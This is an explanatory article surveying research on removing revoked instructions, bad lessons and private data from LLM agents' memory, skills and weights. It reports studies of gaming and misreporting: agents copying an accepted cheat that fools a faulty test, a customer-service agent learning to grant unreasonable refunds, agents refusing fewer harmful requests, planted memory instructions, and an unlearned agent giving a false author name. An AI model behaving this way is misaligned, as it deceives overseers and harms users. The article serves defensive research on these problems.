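The agents failed partly because memory systems usually pass the model only the text of each record, without its date or status. The model therefore received two contradictory rules with nothing to indicate which was current. Instructing it to disregard superseded facts lowered the unsafe rate only to 37.2%, while filtering out revoked records beforehand lowered it to zero. More capable models weren't reliably safer.

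Shen and colleagues think the old rules ranked first because their more absolute wording scored higher in the search. They wrote all nine scenarios themselves, so real memories may not show such a consistent pattern. The 43.1% also comes from a setup in which they inserted both rules directly, and the harm a revoked rule does depends heavily on how the software stores the change. When they supplied the change as ordinary text, agents acted unsafely in 10% of trials with Graphiti and 5% with cognee, but in 45% with Zep.

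An agent's own notes can also keep a revoked rule in effect. In a test on Graphiti, the researchers let an agent act on the old rule and then saved its decision as a new record. Later agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter on, because the new record was not marked as revoked. When Graphiti processed the decisions normally, it discarded most of them, and the unsafe rate was 8% to 13%. An application that deliberately logs decisions would have an unsafe rate closer to the higher figures.

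### A preference that Alice takes back

Suppose Alice tells her agent in January, "For Monday meetings in Leeds, always book me on the 6:40 train." The agent saves this as a note and sets up a task that buys the ticket every Friday. In March she says, "No more early starts, please." The agent saves a second note, "Alice no longer wants early starts", and changes nothing else.

Alice then asks for a train to Leeds for Monday's meeting. The January note mentions the train, Leeds, Monday and meetings, while the March note mentions none of them. A search by meaning would probably also rank the January note higher, because it is about the same trip. If the software supplies only the best match, the correction never reaches the model. If it supplies both notes without dates, the model has to guess which one is current. Even if Alice asks for nothing, the Friday task buys the 6:40 ticket without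 searching her preferences.

*Overwriting* the January note would solve the search problem, because only the new preference would remain. But the agent would first have to connect a remark about early starts to a note about Leeds. The agent would also lose the history, so it couldn't explain in April why it booked the 6:40 in February. And the old wording may survive in the raw log, as it often did after the replacement requests in BEMULA.

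*Marking the note as invalid* keeps the history. The agent records that the preference applied from January to March, and the software leaves the note out of ordinary searches. This works only if every search applies the filter, including searches by other agents that share the memory. The records also need dates. An early version of a filter by Shen and colleagues used the order of search results to judge which record was newer. On a memory without dates, it hid the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from zero to 100%.

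*Deleting* the note removes the wording as well, which Alice would want if it contained something private. But as with the instruction about the cleaner, the agent could later find the preference in its old log and save it again.

Marking a withdrawn instruction as invalid and filtering it out of every search seems best. Deletion is better for private information, and overwriting is fine for a harmless fact that has changed.

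None of the three stops the Friday task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats cached plans as a separate place to check. To find the task, the agent needs a record linking it to the January note. Otherwise, it has to search its scheduled tasks for any that might depend on early trains.

It also shouldn't assume the opposite of what Alice withdrew. *REMM* (2026) gives the example of a robot that recorded an object as being in a bowl. If the robot withdraws that record, it must also withdraw its conclusion about where the object is, but it hasn't learned that the object is anywhere else, so it has to look again. Similarly, Alice has ruled out the 6:40 without choosing another train, so the agent should ask her.

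### Remembering the withdrawal

The old behaviour can come back even if no log of it survives. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot that goes to the medicine cabinet whenever its owner mentions pills, which could reveal the owner's illness to an intruder. The robot may relearn this route after its memory of it is deleted, so they also prevent the behaviour. A second model turns the owner's request into detailed instructions for the agent, and they train this model on which instructions worked when the agent tried them.

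Permissions need an even more detailed record. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent is allowed to edit a document because of two earlier grants, and revoking the first makes a later edit unauthorized. An agent that had saved only "I may edit this document" couldn't tell how the revocation affected that permission. An agent has to remember where each permission came from for as long as someone might withdraw it.

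When the thing to remember is a secret, such as Alice's deleted door code, the record can't contain it in readable form. The filter that Saleh and colleagues tested therefore uses a *keyed fingerprint*. When Alice deletes the code, the software computes

fingerprint = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, "door code: 74200")

and keeps only the result. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a key and a text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. The software later computes the fingerprint of each proposed memory with the same key and compares the two.

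The fingerprint needs a key because there are only 100,000 possible five-digit codes, and anyone who stole a fingerprint made without a key could try them all almost instantly. If the software uses a key, a thief needs both the key and the fingerprint, so the software should store them separately and let the agent read neither.

The filter catches only exact matches, so changing a capital letter or adding a space is enough to get past it. A developer could standardize spaces and capitals before computing the fingerprint, but a description such as "Alice's house number followed by two zeros" would still pass. The filter also can't represent a withdrawn instruction, because the agent could phrase it in countless ways.

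Fingerprints therefore suit codes, account numbers and email addresses, while a withdrawn instruction needs a record that the model can read. If Alice later wants the fingerprint gone too, the developer can destroy the key. The fingerprint then reveals almost nothing about the code, but the filter can no longer stop the agent from saving the code again.

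## Experiments on removing a bad lesson

A *bad lesson* is a behaviour that an agent adopted from experience and that turned out to be wrong or unsafe, or one that somebody planted. A user who takes back an instruction knows what it was, but with a bad lesson people may know only that the agent has started to behave badly. Before the operator (whoever runs the agent) can remove the lesson, they have to find out what the agent learned it from, and it may not be contained in any single record.

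Sometimes a combination of records causes the fault. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write short skills from its own runs on command-line tasks. Their filter tested each new skill alone, then tested the skills together. Without the joint test, the agent used 58 skills instead of 37 and solved 64% of the tasks instead of 72%, although every extra skill had passed the individual test. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent's behaviour could also change with the order in which it consolidated its experiences, even when each experience was valid.

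Sometimes the fault is that something is missing, so there is nothing to delete. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents that rewrite their skills without feedback lose items they need, and that putting these items back restores much of the lost success rate.

### Learning from their own runs

Many agents save past tasks with their solutions and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, an effect the paper calls *experience-following*. This helps when the stored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and save it as another example, which makes the next repetition more likely.

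The team compared rules for saving and deleting records on three agents. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one recognizes network attacks. Under the team's deletion rule, the software deletes a saved record if the agent has used it more than a set number of times and did badly on average in those tasks. The table gives each agent's success rate.

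| Memory rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting memory, save nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Save runs that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, and delete by results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Save runs that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, and delete by results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

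Agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. Deleting records based on their results is an attractive way to remove bad lessons because nobody has to understand what is wrong with a record. But it needs a reliable judge. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the third agent's performance by more than seven percentage points because the model sometimes removed good examples. Operators seldom have the right answers to check results against. Even a correct record can do harm if it resembles new tasks that need a different answer.

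A bad lesson can also come from apparent success. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent save strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Afterwards it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60 its safety had dropped sharply, although the researchers measured this with only ten test questions.

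They also tested several models with hand-written memories of this kind. No model acted unsafely without the memories, but with them the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered this only to 51.4%.

### Learning from other agents

Agents that work together can pick up bad lessons from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by writing forbidden code to fool it. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Behavior varied widely between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw an accepted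 cheat, it always reported the faulty test.

Marking the cheat as wrong gave limited protection. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Rejecting it withdraws the permission but leaves the code available to copy. An operator who finds a cheat in a shared record should therefore probably remove it from what other agents read, rather than just label it.

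Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also tested whether the lesson carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had come across an accepted cheat earlier cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So a restart removed most of the effect, although the notes may have passed on a little of it.

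In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The cheating may not have carried over because the networks never marked a cheat as accepted. All of these agents had fixed weights, so the operator could remove the lesson by deleting text. Deleting text would no longer be enough if a developer trained a model on the accepted submissions.

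### Finding what taught the lesson

Removing one record at a time to see whether a behaviour stops can miss the cause when more than one record is enough to produce it. *R²Orch* (2026) gives the example of an agent with two skills, either of which is enough to succeed at a task. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both makes the agent fail every time. Similarly, if two notes both encourage refunds, deleting either one leaves the habit in place, and a tester may conclude that neither note caused it. Testing pairs would catch this, but Shang's agent had collected 179 skills after five rounds, which form 15,931 pairs.

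Comparing versions can narrow the search. *SkillEvo* (2026) checks each revised skill against the original to see whether facts have disappeared over time, and against the previous version to see whether the latest revision introduced an error. Similarly, Shao and colleagues read the logs from just before the collapse to find the refund that led to it.

That works for a sudden change. But Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually, over 200 training steps, in models trained on self-generated data. They observed such declines even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, so an investigator would have had no date or suspicious example to start from.

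Scanning memories for suspicious text doesn't work well either. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 planted memories that scores each clean-up procedure as follows:

recovery score = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

E is the share of planted memories removed, U measures how much useful memory survives, and R measures how well the clean-up prevents the planted material from coming back. A procedure with E = 0.9, U = 0.6 and R = 1 scores 0.72. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. A scanner that looks for typical attack wording and leaked secrets scored 0.036, because a plausible false statement contains neither. Records of where each memory came from, and the ability to restore an earlier version, were much more useful.

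If a bad lesson is in the model's weights, the search for its source has to cover the training examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a given example counted for less in training. Influence functions suit a fixed set of examples better than a stream of conversations in which each reply depends on the last.

### Removing it from the weights

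Ordinary unlearning assumes that the operator knows the whole forget set. Goel and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). In *corrective unlearning*, some set M of the training data is wrong or manipulated, and the operator has found only part of it, F. The share found is

γ = |F| / |M|

If 100 examples taught the bad lesson and the operator has found 60 of them, γ is 0.6. Retraining without those 60 is the usual standard for unlearning, but the new model can still learn the same lesson from the other 40. Goel and colleagues found that popular unlearning methods, and even retraining, failed to correct the model on the affected kind of data unless the operator had identified nearly all the bad examples.

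*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), citing experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, reports that existing methods get worse quickly once γ falls below 0.8. These methods also fail against deliberate corruption and large-scale *data poisoning*, where someone plants training examples to change a model's behaviour.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) did better in Goel's experiments. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. SSD removed a planted response to a hidden visual pattern when the operator knew only some of the poisoned examples, probably because all the poisoned examples relied on the same pattern and therefore on much the same weights. Unrelated mistakes would have no such common mechanism. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

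Removal can fail even with a complete list of the bad examples. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the model's owners had identified all the poisoned data and found that the results varied greatly with the type of poisoning. When the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy. These experiments mostly used image classifiers, in which a label is either right or wrong. An agent's habit of giving refunds too easily is harder to define, and harder still to trace to specific examples.

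Two other kinds of unlearning apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions over others. *Trajectory unlearning* aims to remove what an agent learned from chosen runs, each a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. *Environment unlearning* aims to remove everything it learned in one setting, such as a particular customer's computer system. The operator has to name the runs or the setting. Neither method would have fixed the broken tool calls that Cursor's model learned to make, because the model would have learned the habit again from the same reward in the next round of training.

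Further training can also improve the model's behaviour without anyone identifying the cause of the problem. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models extra safety training. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### Repairing memory and skills

The operator of an agent with text memory can at least delete a faulty skill once they have found it. Shang and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their unfiltered agent's success rate rose from 48% of tasks in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth as bad skills accumulated. Removing the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Removing both those skills and everything derived from them recovered 6.7 points.

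One of the eight was a skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program. The agent had used it to write two later skills, which kept causing failures in four of seven related tasks after the original was removed. The case shows how a lesson can persist in skills derived from it, although the test had only 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

*Rollback* means restoring a saved copy of the memory from before the trouble began. Shang and colleagues' claim that the damage is irreversible applies only to removing skills from the current library. Going back to the library of round three would presumably bring back the 62%, but the agent would lose everything it had learned since. The operator would also have to choose the copy carefully, because the conflict skill dates from round three. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) makes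 the general point that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain an invalid document or an outdated plan. Lin and colleagues add that every deletion and withdrawal of permission since the copy was saved must still apply after it is restored.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offer any form of rollback. Support for undoing actions an agent has taken outside its own system, such as paying a refund, is even rarer.

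Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, try to keep more of the later learning. Their method works in four steps:

1. Take the faulty record and everything derived from it out of use.
2. Work out which of the derived items the agent could rebuild from valid material.
3. Choose which of these are worth the cost, and rebuild an item only if the items it needs are also rebuilt.
4. Test each new version before putting it back into use.

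Step 3 chooses which items to rebuild by maximizing their total value minus λ times their total cost, where λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. The method recovered 91% to 94% of what rebuilding everything would have recovered, for 57% to 76% of the cost.

The method rebuilds more when the operator corrects the faulty record than when they only delete it. On a set of tool-use tasks, it rebuilt 45.1% of the candidates after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. On tasks that depend heavily on earlier sessions, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%, because most of the derived items there needed the deleted record as an input. An operator who knows the right answer should supply it rather than only delete the wrong one.

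The method also needs nearly perfect lineage records. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide a whole chain of items. Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent could see when it wrote a new one. And if the lesson has also reached an adapter's weights, repairing the text doesn't remove it from them.

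The remaining approach is to have the agent redo its work from corrected memory. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer. They measured how often the agent then got the answer right, and how often it still did so when given the same request in a new session with the repaired memory. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of cases in which the repair worked and lasted.

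| Repair | Right at first | Lasting | Useful memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Delete the faulty memory, redo the affected steps that the answer needs | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Delete the faulty memory, redo nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

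Clearing the memory did badly because the agent needed some of what it lost. Redoing only the affected steps, the method Wang and colleagues propose, gave the most correct answers at first, but over a quarter of them went wrong again. Most of these relapses involved outdated facts that an earlier update should have removed. The repairs lasted best when nearly everything was redone, which took four times as many model calls. On 50 harder cases, most with several faulty memories, the proposed method made lasting repairs in 64%, compared with 24% when a model decided what to repair.

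All these methods received a list of the faulty memories in advance, so the comparison does not test how well they find the cause. It also provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. The proposed method kept 141 of the 143 it considered, because its lenient check passes any memory with at least one source not known to be faulty.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could identify and remove harmful instructions planted in their memories. It covered 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, and each agent received a neutral request to clean up that didn't name the planted content. On average, the agents removed or neutralized the instruction in 86.3% of cases, but they did so without losing any required useful memory in only 56.1%. The same memory system, A-MEM, produced both the best result (93%) and the worst (21%), depending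 on the agent software and model used with it, so developers can't assume that a memory system will work as well in their product as it did in another.

Some planted material is hard to remove cleanly by any method because it shares a sentence with something the user needs. In *memorywire*'s tests, every automatic procedure short of wiping the memory failed on such entries. Its recovery tool takes them out of use and leaves a person to decide what to do with them.

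## Experiments on agents that combine weights, memory and tools

Information removed from an agent's weights, memory or tools can be restored from one of the others. Suppose a developer trained the model on conversations containing Alice's door code, the agent saved the code in a note, and Alice once emailed it to her cleaner. If the developer removes the code only from the weights, the agent brings it back into the model's context when it retrieves the note. If the developer deletes only the note, the model may produce the code from its weights in a later conversation and save it again. The new note has no recorded link to Alice's original message, so deleting everything derived from that message will miss it. Even if the weights and memory no longer contain the code, the agent can find it in Alice's email and save it again.

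Xu and colleagues use the term *split forgetting* for cases where information is removed from one place but another place still reveals it or lets the agent act on it. The studies in their survey cover only parts of this problem, and none tests plans, tool outputs, shared memory and separately owned agents together.

### Memory first, then weights

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, use the word *backflow* for information that returns to an agent through its memory or its weights. Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans both in a fixed order:

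1. Block the target memories from every search.
2. Delete them, along with entries that depend only on them, and mark affected summaries as outdated.
3. Train the model to respond to the forget set as a model with random weights would, while training it normally on the retain set.

SBU starts with memory because the agent adds retrieved memories to the model's context. If the door code were still in memory during step 3, it could appear in that context, and the update might train the model on the information the developer wanted to remove. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test the reverse order. It compares SBU only with each half of the method alone.

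This order also leaves time for the model to produce the code and save it in a new note before step 3 finishes. The blocklist wouldn't stop this, because it holds the identifiers of deleted memories and the new note would have a different identifier. A developer could pause memory writing until the weights have been updated.

The main test used a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. The agent had to forget 100 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection.

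| Version | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on new questions | Membership inference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The AUC in the last column is the probability that the membership test ranks a random training example above a random example the model never saw. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the fall from 0.637 to 0.552 is an improvement in privacy.

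The 73.0% accuracy on the forgotten questions doesn't mean that 73% of the private information survived, because these are public multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from medical knowledge it learned elsewhere. An agent that had never seen them would probably get about 90% right, as this one does on new questions. SBU therefore made the agent unusually bad at the forgotten questions, which can itself reveal that they were removed. Someone who guessed that every wrongly answered question was a forgotten one would reach an AUC of about 0.60, higher than the reported 0.552. Accuracy after unlearning would be much more informative for a fact like a door code, which the model can't work out from general knowledge, but the experiment included no such facts.

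The results also only modestly support the idea of backflow. If memory had been feeding the answers back, the agent with cleaned weights and an untouched memory should have done much better on the forgotten questions than the agent with both cleaned, but it did better by only 1.3 percentage points. The AUC is stronger evidence for cleaning both, since it fell further when both were cleaned than when either was cleaned alone.

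In a separate demonstration, the agent stored some questions, used them, received a deletion request and was then asked the same questions again. Searches for the deleted items went from always succeeding to never succeeding, as expected with a working blocklist. But Xu and colleagues point out that keeping an item out of search results does not necessarily stop the agent from answering.

### Adding memory and search to an unlearned model

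Lin and colleagues built AUBench, a benchmark that tests agents using TOFU's invented authors. They first trained each model on facts about 200 authors, then used gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent or NPO to make it forget ten of them. They then added a memory (Mem0), a tool that searches a fixed set of local pages, or both.

They scored each answer by the words it shares with a reference answer:

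F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The table gives this score as a percentage, first for the forgotten authors and then for the retained ones. Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.8 and 50.2, and Qwen3 8B scored 43.6 and 43.4.

| Model and method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5, 48.7 | 44.7, 69.7 | 16.4, 24.8 | 18.8, 26.1 |
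| Llama, KL | 47.9, 50.4 | 45.9, 71.2 | 16.9, 24.8 | 19.1, 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0, 34.4 | 32.1, 46.9 | 14.5, 15.2 | 15.8, 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9, 32.0 | 22.0, 52.6 | 4.1, 5.3 | 14.5, 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8, 19.1 | 30.1, 48.8 | 14.9, 18.7 | 36.9, 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9, 24.7 | 27.5, 51.6 | 10.7, 15.1 | 18.3, 52.8 |

On Qwen, KL had the lowest score on the forgotten authors when the model was tested alone (16.8) and the highest in the complete agent (36.9). A developer who chose a method by testing only the model would have picked the one that did worst in the complete agent.

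The cause is much less clear. Lin and colleagues write in the text that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but in the caption of their opening figure they write that the memory and the documents "contain no record of the forget entity". Their description of the search tool's data doesn't resolve this conflict, because it lists records for 200 authors, which would be all of them.

The scores fit the caption better. Averaged over the six rows, memory raised the score by 21.9 points for retained authors but only 4.0 for forgotten ones. The gains should have been closer if the memory had held equally good notes on both groups. If the caption is right, memory can't have supplied the missing facts, though notes about other authors may have helped the model phrase its answers or prompted it to use knowledge left in its weights.

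KL's low starting score reflected general damage to the model's answers rather than selective forgetting, since the model alone did almost as badly on the authors it was supposed to remember (19.1). Much of the later rise may just be recovery from that damage. Search contributed almost nothing to the rise, because the complete agent called the search tool on only 0.5% of questions about forgotten authors.

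Scores as low as 16.8 are weak evidence about forgetting, because they could come from completely wrong answers. In one example, the right answer was that an author's parents, a lawyer and a zoologist, had shaped the author's style. On its own, Qwen left out both parents, invented a different childhood, and scored 22.5. With search, it described a different author and scored 16.9.

The search results are the weakest part. Adding search lowered scores for both retained and forgotten authors in every row, so the results mostly reflect agents failing to use the tool. After gradient difference, Qwen with search gave an empty answer to 58.0% of questions about forgotten authors and 52.9% of questions about retained ones, so its low score of 4.1 on forgotten authors is weak evidence of forgetting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also never ran the original models with memory or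 search, so we don't know how well the same agents would have done before unlearning.

### Looking the answer up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on tools in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*. They asked questions about real famous people and the Harry Potter books, and also ran the original models with tools. The tools included web search and local databases on the same people and books, so the answers were easy to find. The scores below measure how much of the reference answer appears in the reply, from 0 to 100.

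Without tools, NPO lowered Qwen3 8B's score on questions about the people it had to forget from 58.2 to 28.3. With tools, the unlearned model scored 86.0, almost the same as the original model's 86.7. After unlearning, the smaller Qwen3 4B scored 9.7 on the Harry Potter questions without tools and 29.8 with them.

Agent software also changes the prompt, which might explain some of the rise. To check, the researchers ran Qwen3 4B in the same software with the tools switched off. After unlearning, the software alone raised the score on famous people by 1.2 points, and the tools added another 22.8. Unlearned models also tended to call tools more often when asked about the forgotten subjects, presumably because they could no longer answer from what they had learned in training.

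Their remedy is a second round of training, in which the unlearned model practises with simulated tools. A separate language model judges each complete run, including the tool calls. For a question about a forgotten subject, the reward is:

- +1 for declining or giving an uninformative reply
- +0.3 for an ambiguous reply that doesn't clearly reveal the answer
- −0.5 for using tools to look for the answer without finding it
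- −1 if related information turns up during the run
- −2 if the final reply reveals the answer

On questions about other subjects, the model gets +1 for a correct, helpful answer and −1 for an unnecessary refusal, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The model tries each question four times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average of the four.

With tools, this lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the forgotten people from 86.0 to 33.8 and Qwen3 4B's from 68.6 to 47.5. On related knowledge that the models were supposed to keep, the larger model's score rose from 80.7 to 85.7 and the smaller one's fell from 60.6 to 55.8. The effect mostly remained when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones. It weakened when a user told the agent to retrieve something before answering, which raised the smaller model's score on the forgotten people from 47.5 to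 59.6.

It is debatable whether an agent that looks something up has failed to forget it. Unlearning aims to match a model that was never trained on the data, and such a model would also search the web and report what it found. By that standard, unlearning has not failed if the agent reads Stephen King's birthplace on a public page. Chen and colleagues have a stricter goal in mind, in which the provider must keep the model from disclosing the subject at all but can't control which tools other companies attach to it. Their training fits that goal, but it is suppression, because the model has to recognize a subject to avoid it.

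The second round of training can also make the agent less honest. One test question asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*. Before this round, the agent searched and correctly named H. P. Lovecraft. Afterwards, it searched and wrongly named Ramsey Campbell. This counts as a success because the forbidden answer is missing, and the rewards for forgotten subjects don't penalize false answers.

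The important question for Alice is whether the agent finds the code on a public page or in her own accounts. If it finds the code in her email, the deletion missed a copy that the agent could still reach. Training the model not to look would be a poor substitute for deleting the email or removing the agent's access to it.

### Losing a skill and losing permission

A developer may also want an agent to stop using a tool, for example because it has a security flaw. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) presents ToolDelete, a method that removes the learned skill from the weights. ToolDelete first collects replies to requests for the unwanted tool from a version of the model that had not yet learned any tools. It then trains the current model to prefer those replies to its own tool calls, while also training it on the tools it should keep. Finally, it adjusts the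 weights to protect general abilities. Without this step, one version's average score on general tests fell from 23.1 to 14.3.

ToolDelete was tested on a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained on 495 tools. Removing a fifth of the tools lowered the model's score on those tools from 75.7 to 28.7. Its score on the remaining tools rose slightly, from 73.1 to 75.1 in the main results and to 73.3 in a second table. The main unwanted effect was on separate test tasks, where the score fell from 60.0 to 53.4.

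A model retrained without the unwanted tools still scored 38.5 on them, apparently because it could work out how to use some of them without training. The model scored only 28.7 after ToolDelete, so the method removed more ability than the training had added. That may be welcome for a dangerous tool, but removing a skill is weak protection by itself. As with the retrained model, a model may be able to work out the skill from the tool's instructions. Cheng and Amiri did not test whether an attacker could restore it.

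*Permission* to use a tool is separate from the skill of using it. Suppose Alice's agent can open her front door through the smart lock's online service. If she cancels the agent's access key, the lock rejects its calls, even if the model can still write them correctly. If a developer removes the skill but leaves the key valid, another agent with the same key can still open the door, and so can this one if it relearns how.

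Cheng and Amiri argue that removing a tool from the list in the prompt isn't enough, because models sometimes ignore instructions and call the tool anyway. As evidence, they report that putting altered examples in the prompt left the score on unwanted tools at 58.3. This is a good argument against relying on the prompt, but it doesn't apply to cancelling the tool's key, which works outside the model.

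Removing the skill is more useful when restricting permissions wouldn't solve the problem. For instance, after a software library changes, a coding agent may keep writing calls for the old version, and controlling its access keys can't prevent that. Removal also helps when a company releases a model's weights and can't control who connects the model to other systems, or which systems they choose.

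Neither step undoes what the agent has already done with a tool. If it used the lock's service to create a guest code last month, that code still opens the door until someone deletes it from the lock.

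## Deleting everything derived from a message, and what it costs

An agent itself writes most of the copies of a message in its memory. Removing them all means deleting everything derived from the message, called its lineage closure, and few systems try. *Always-On Agents* found only 66 works that deal with forgetting. Their most common approach is to rank old records lower in searches, which leaves every record in place.

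Software can reliably find everything derived from a message only if it recorded which messages and earlier memories each new memory came from when the agent wrote it. Deleting everything it finds removes useful memories along with the unwanted ones, and how many useful ones are lost depends on what the developer counts as a source.

### What counts as a parent

Suppose the agent writes "Alice has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday" while its context holds twenty messages, one of which gives her door code. The developer has to decide whether the door code message is a parent of this fact.

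The *sound rule*, which is behind the context confinement lemma, counts everything the model saw while writing a memory as a parent of that memory, including any recent conversation the software adds and every memory it retrieved. Recording the parents is easy because the software only has to log what it put in the prompt. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for teams of agents, does something similar to trace planted information. Each new memory inherits the identifiers of the retrieved memories and visible sources.

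Under the *attributed rule*, a new memory's parents are only the items that seem to have contributed to it. Ameur and colleagues tested a simple version that picks the three items in the context whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's. The door code message would probably not be among the three for the dentist's appointment, so deleting the message would not delete the appointment.

In a test where a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the memory, forgetting one message removed an average of 2.5 derived memories under the attributed rule and 58.2 under the sound rule. But the attributed rule sometimes missed a parent that the model had used. For 3 of 35 planted secrets, a surviving memory mentioned the secret's topic, such as a new door code, but not the secret itself. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened for 13 of 71 secrets. Ameur and colleagues therefore advise anyone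 who uses the attributed rule not to claim that it erases derived data.

Memories written before the software began recording lineage have no recorded parents, even if they were derived from the deleted message. Xu and colleagues recommend disclosing unknown lineage separately, so that nobody assumes these memories are unaffected.

### Memories with other sources

Deleting everything derived from a message can seem wasteful when a memory has other sources. *Stashbird* (2026) stores facts as relations between people and things, and lists the conversations that support each relation. When a user deletes a conversation, the software removes it from those lists and deletes only the relations left with no support. If Alice mentioned her job in two conversations, deleting one leaves the job in memory. The system excludes summaries of groups of related facts from searches until it has rewritten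 them.

The SBU method by Wang and colleagues also counts references so that it can keep shared items, but their description is inconsistent. In the text, memories with valid sources survive, while the formal definition removes everything reachable from the deleted message. A developer who followed the definition would delete far more than one who followed the text.

Keeping an item is reasonable if each remaining source supports the whole item on its own, as with Alice's job. Keeping merged text is not safe. If Alice deletes the source of her door code, the entry that combined it with a dentist's appointment still has one source, but it also still contains the code. Even a simple fact may keep a detail or phrase that came only from the deleted conversation. It is safer to delete the item and rewrite it from the remaining sources.

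### Linera

Even when the closure is known, the software can't delete copies it can't reach, such as those in last night's backup. Linera, a system that Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, encrypts every memory under a key that depends on its parents' keys. Destroying one message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, wherever the copies are.

The software gives each item a random label, called a tag, and holds one secret state, S. From S and a tag it can compute a number, F(S, tag). The keys are:

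key of a message = F(S, its tag)

key of a derived memory = HKDF(keys of all its parents, F(S, its tag))

HKDF is a standard function that turns its inputs into a new key. Without all of the inputs, nobody can feasibly compute the result. For Alice's door code, this works as follows:

1. Alice sends the message. The software computes its key from S and stores the message in encrypted form.
2. That evening the agent writes the summary and the fact. The model saw all of the day's messages, so the keys of both memories depend on the keys of all those messages.
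3. A week later the agent writes the profile entry from the summary, so the entry's key depends on the summary's key.
4. Alice asks the agent to forget the message. The software changes S so that it can no longer produce the message's number.
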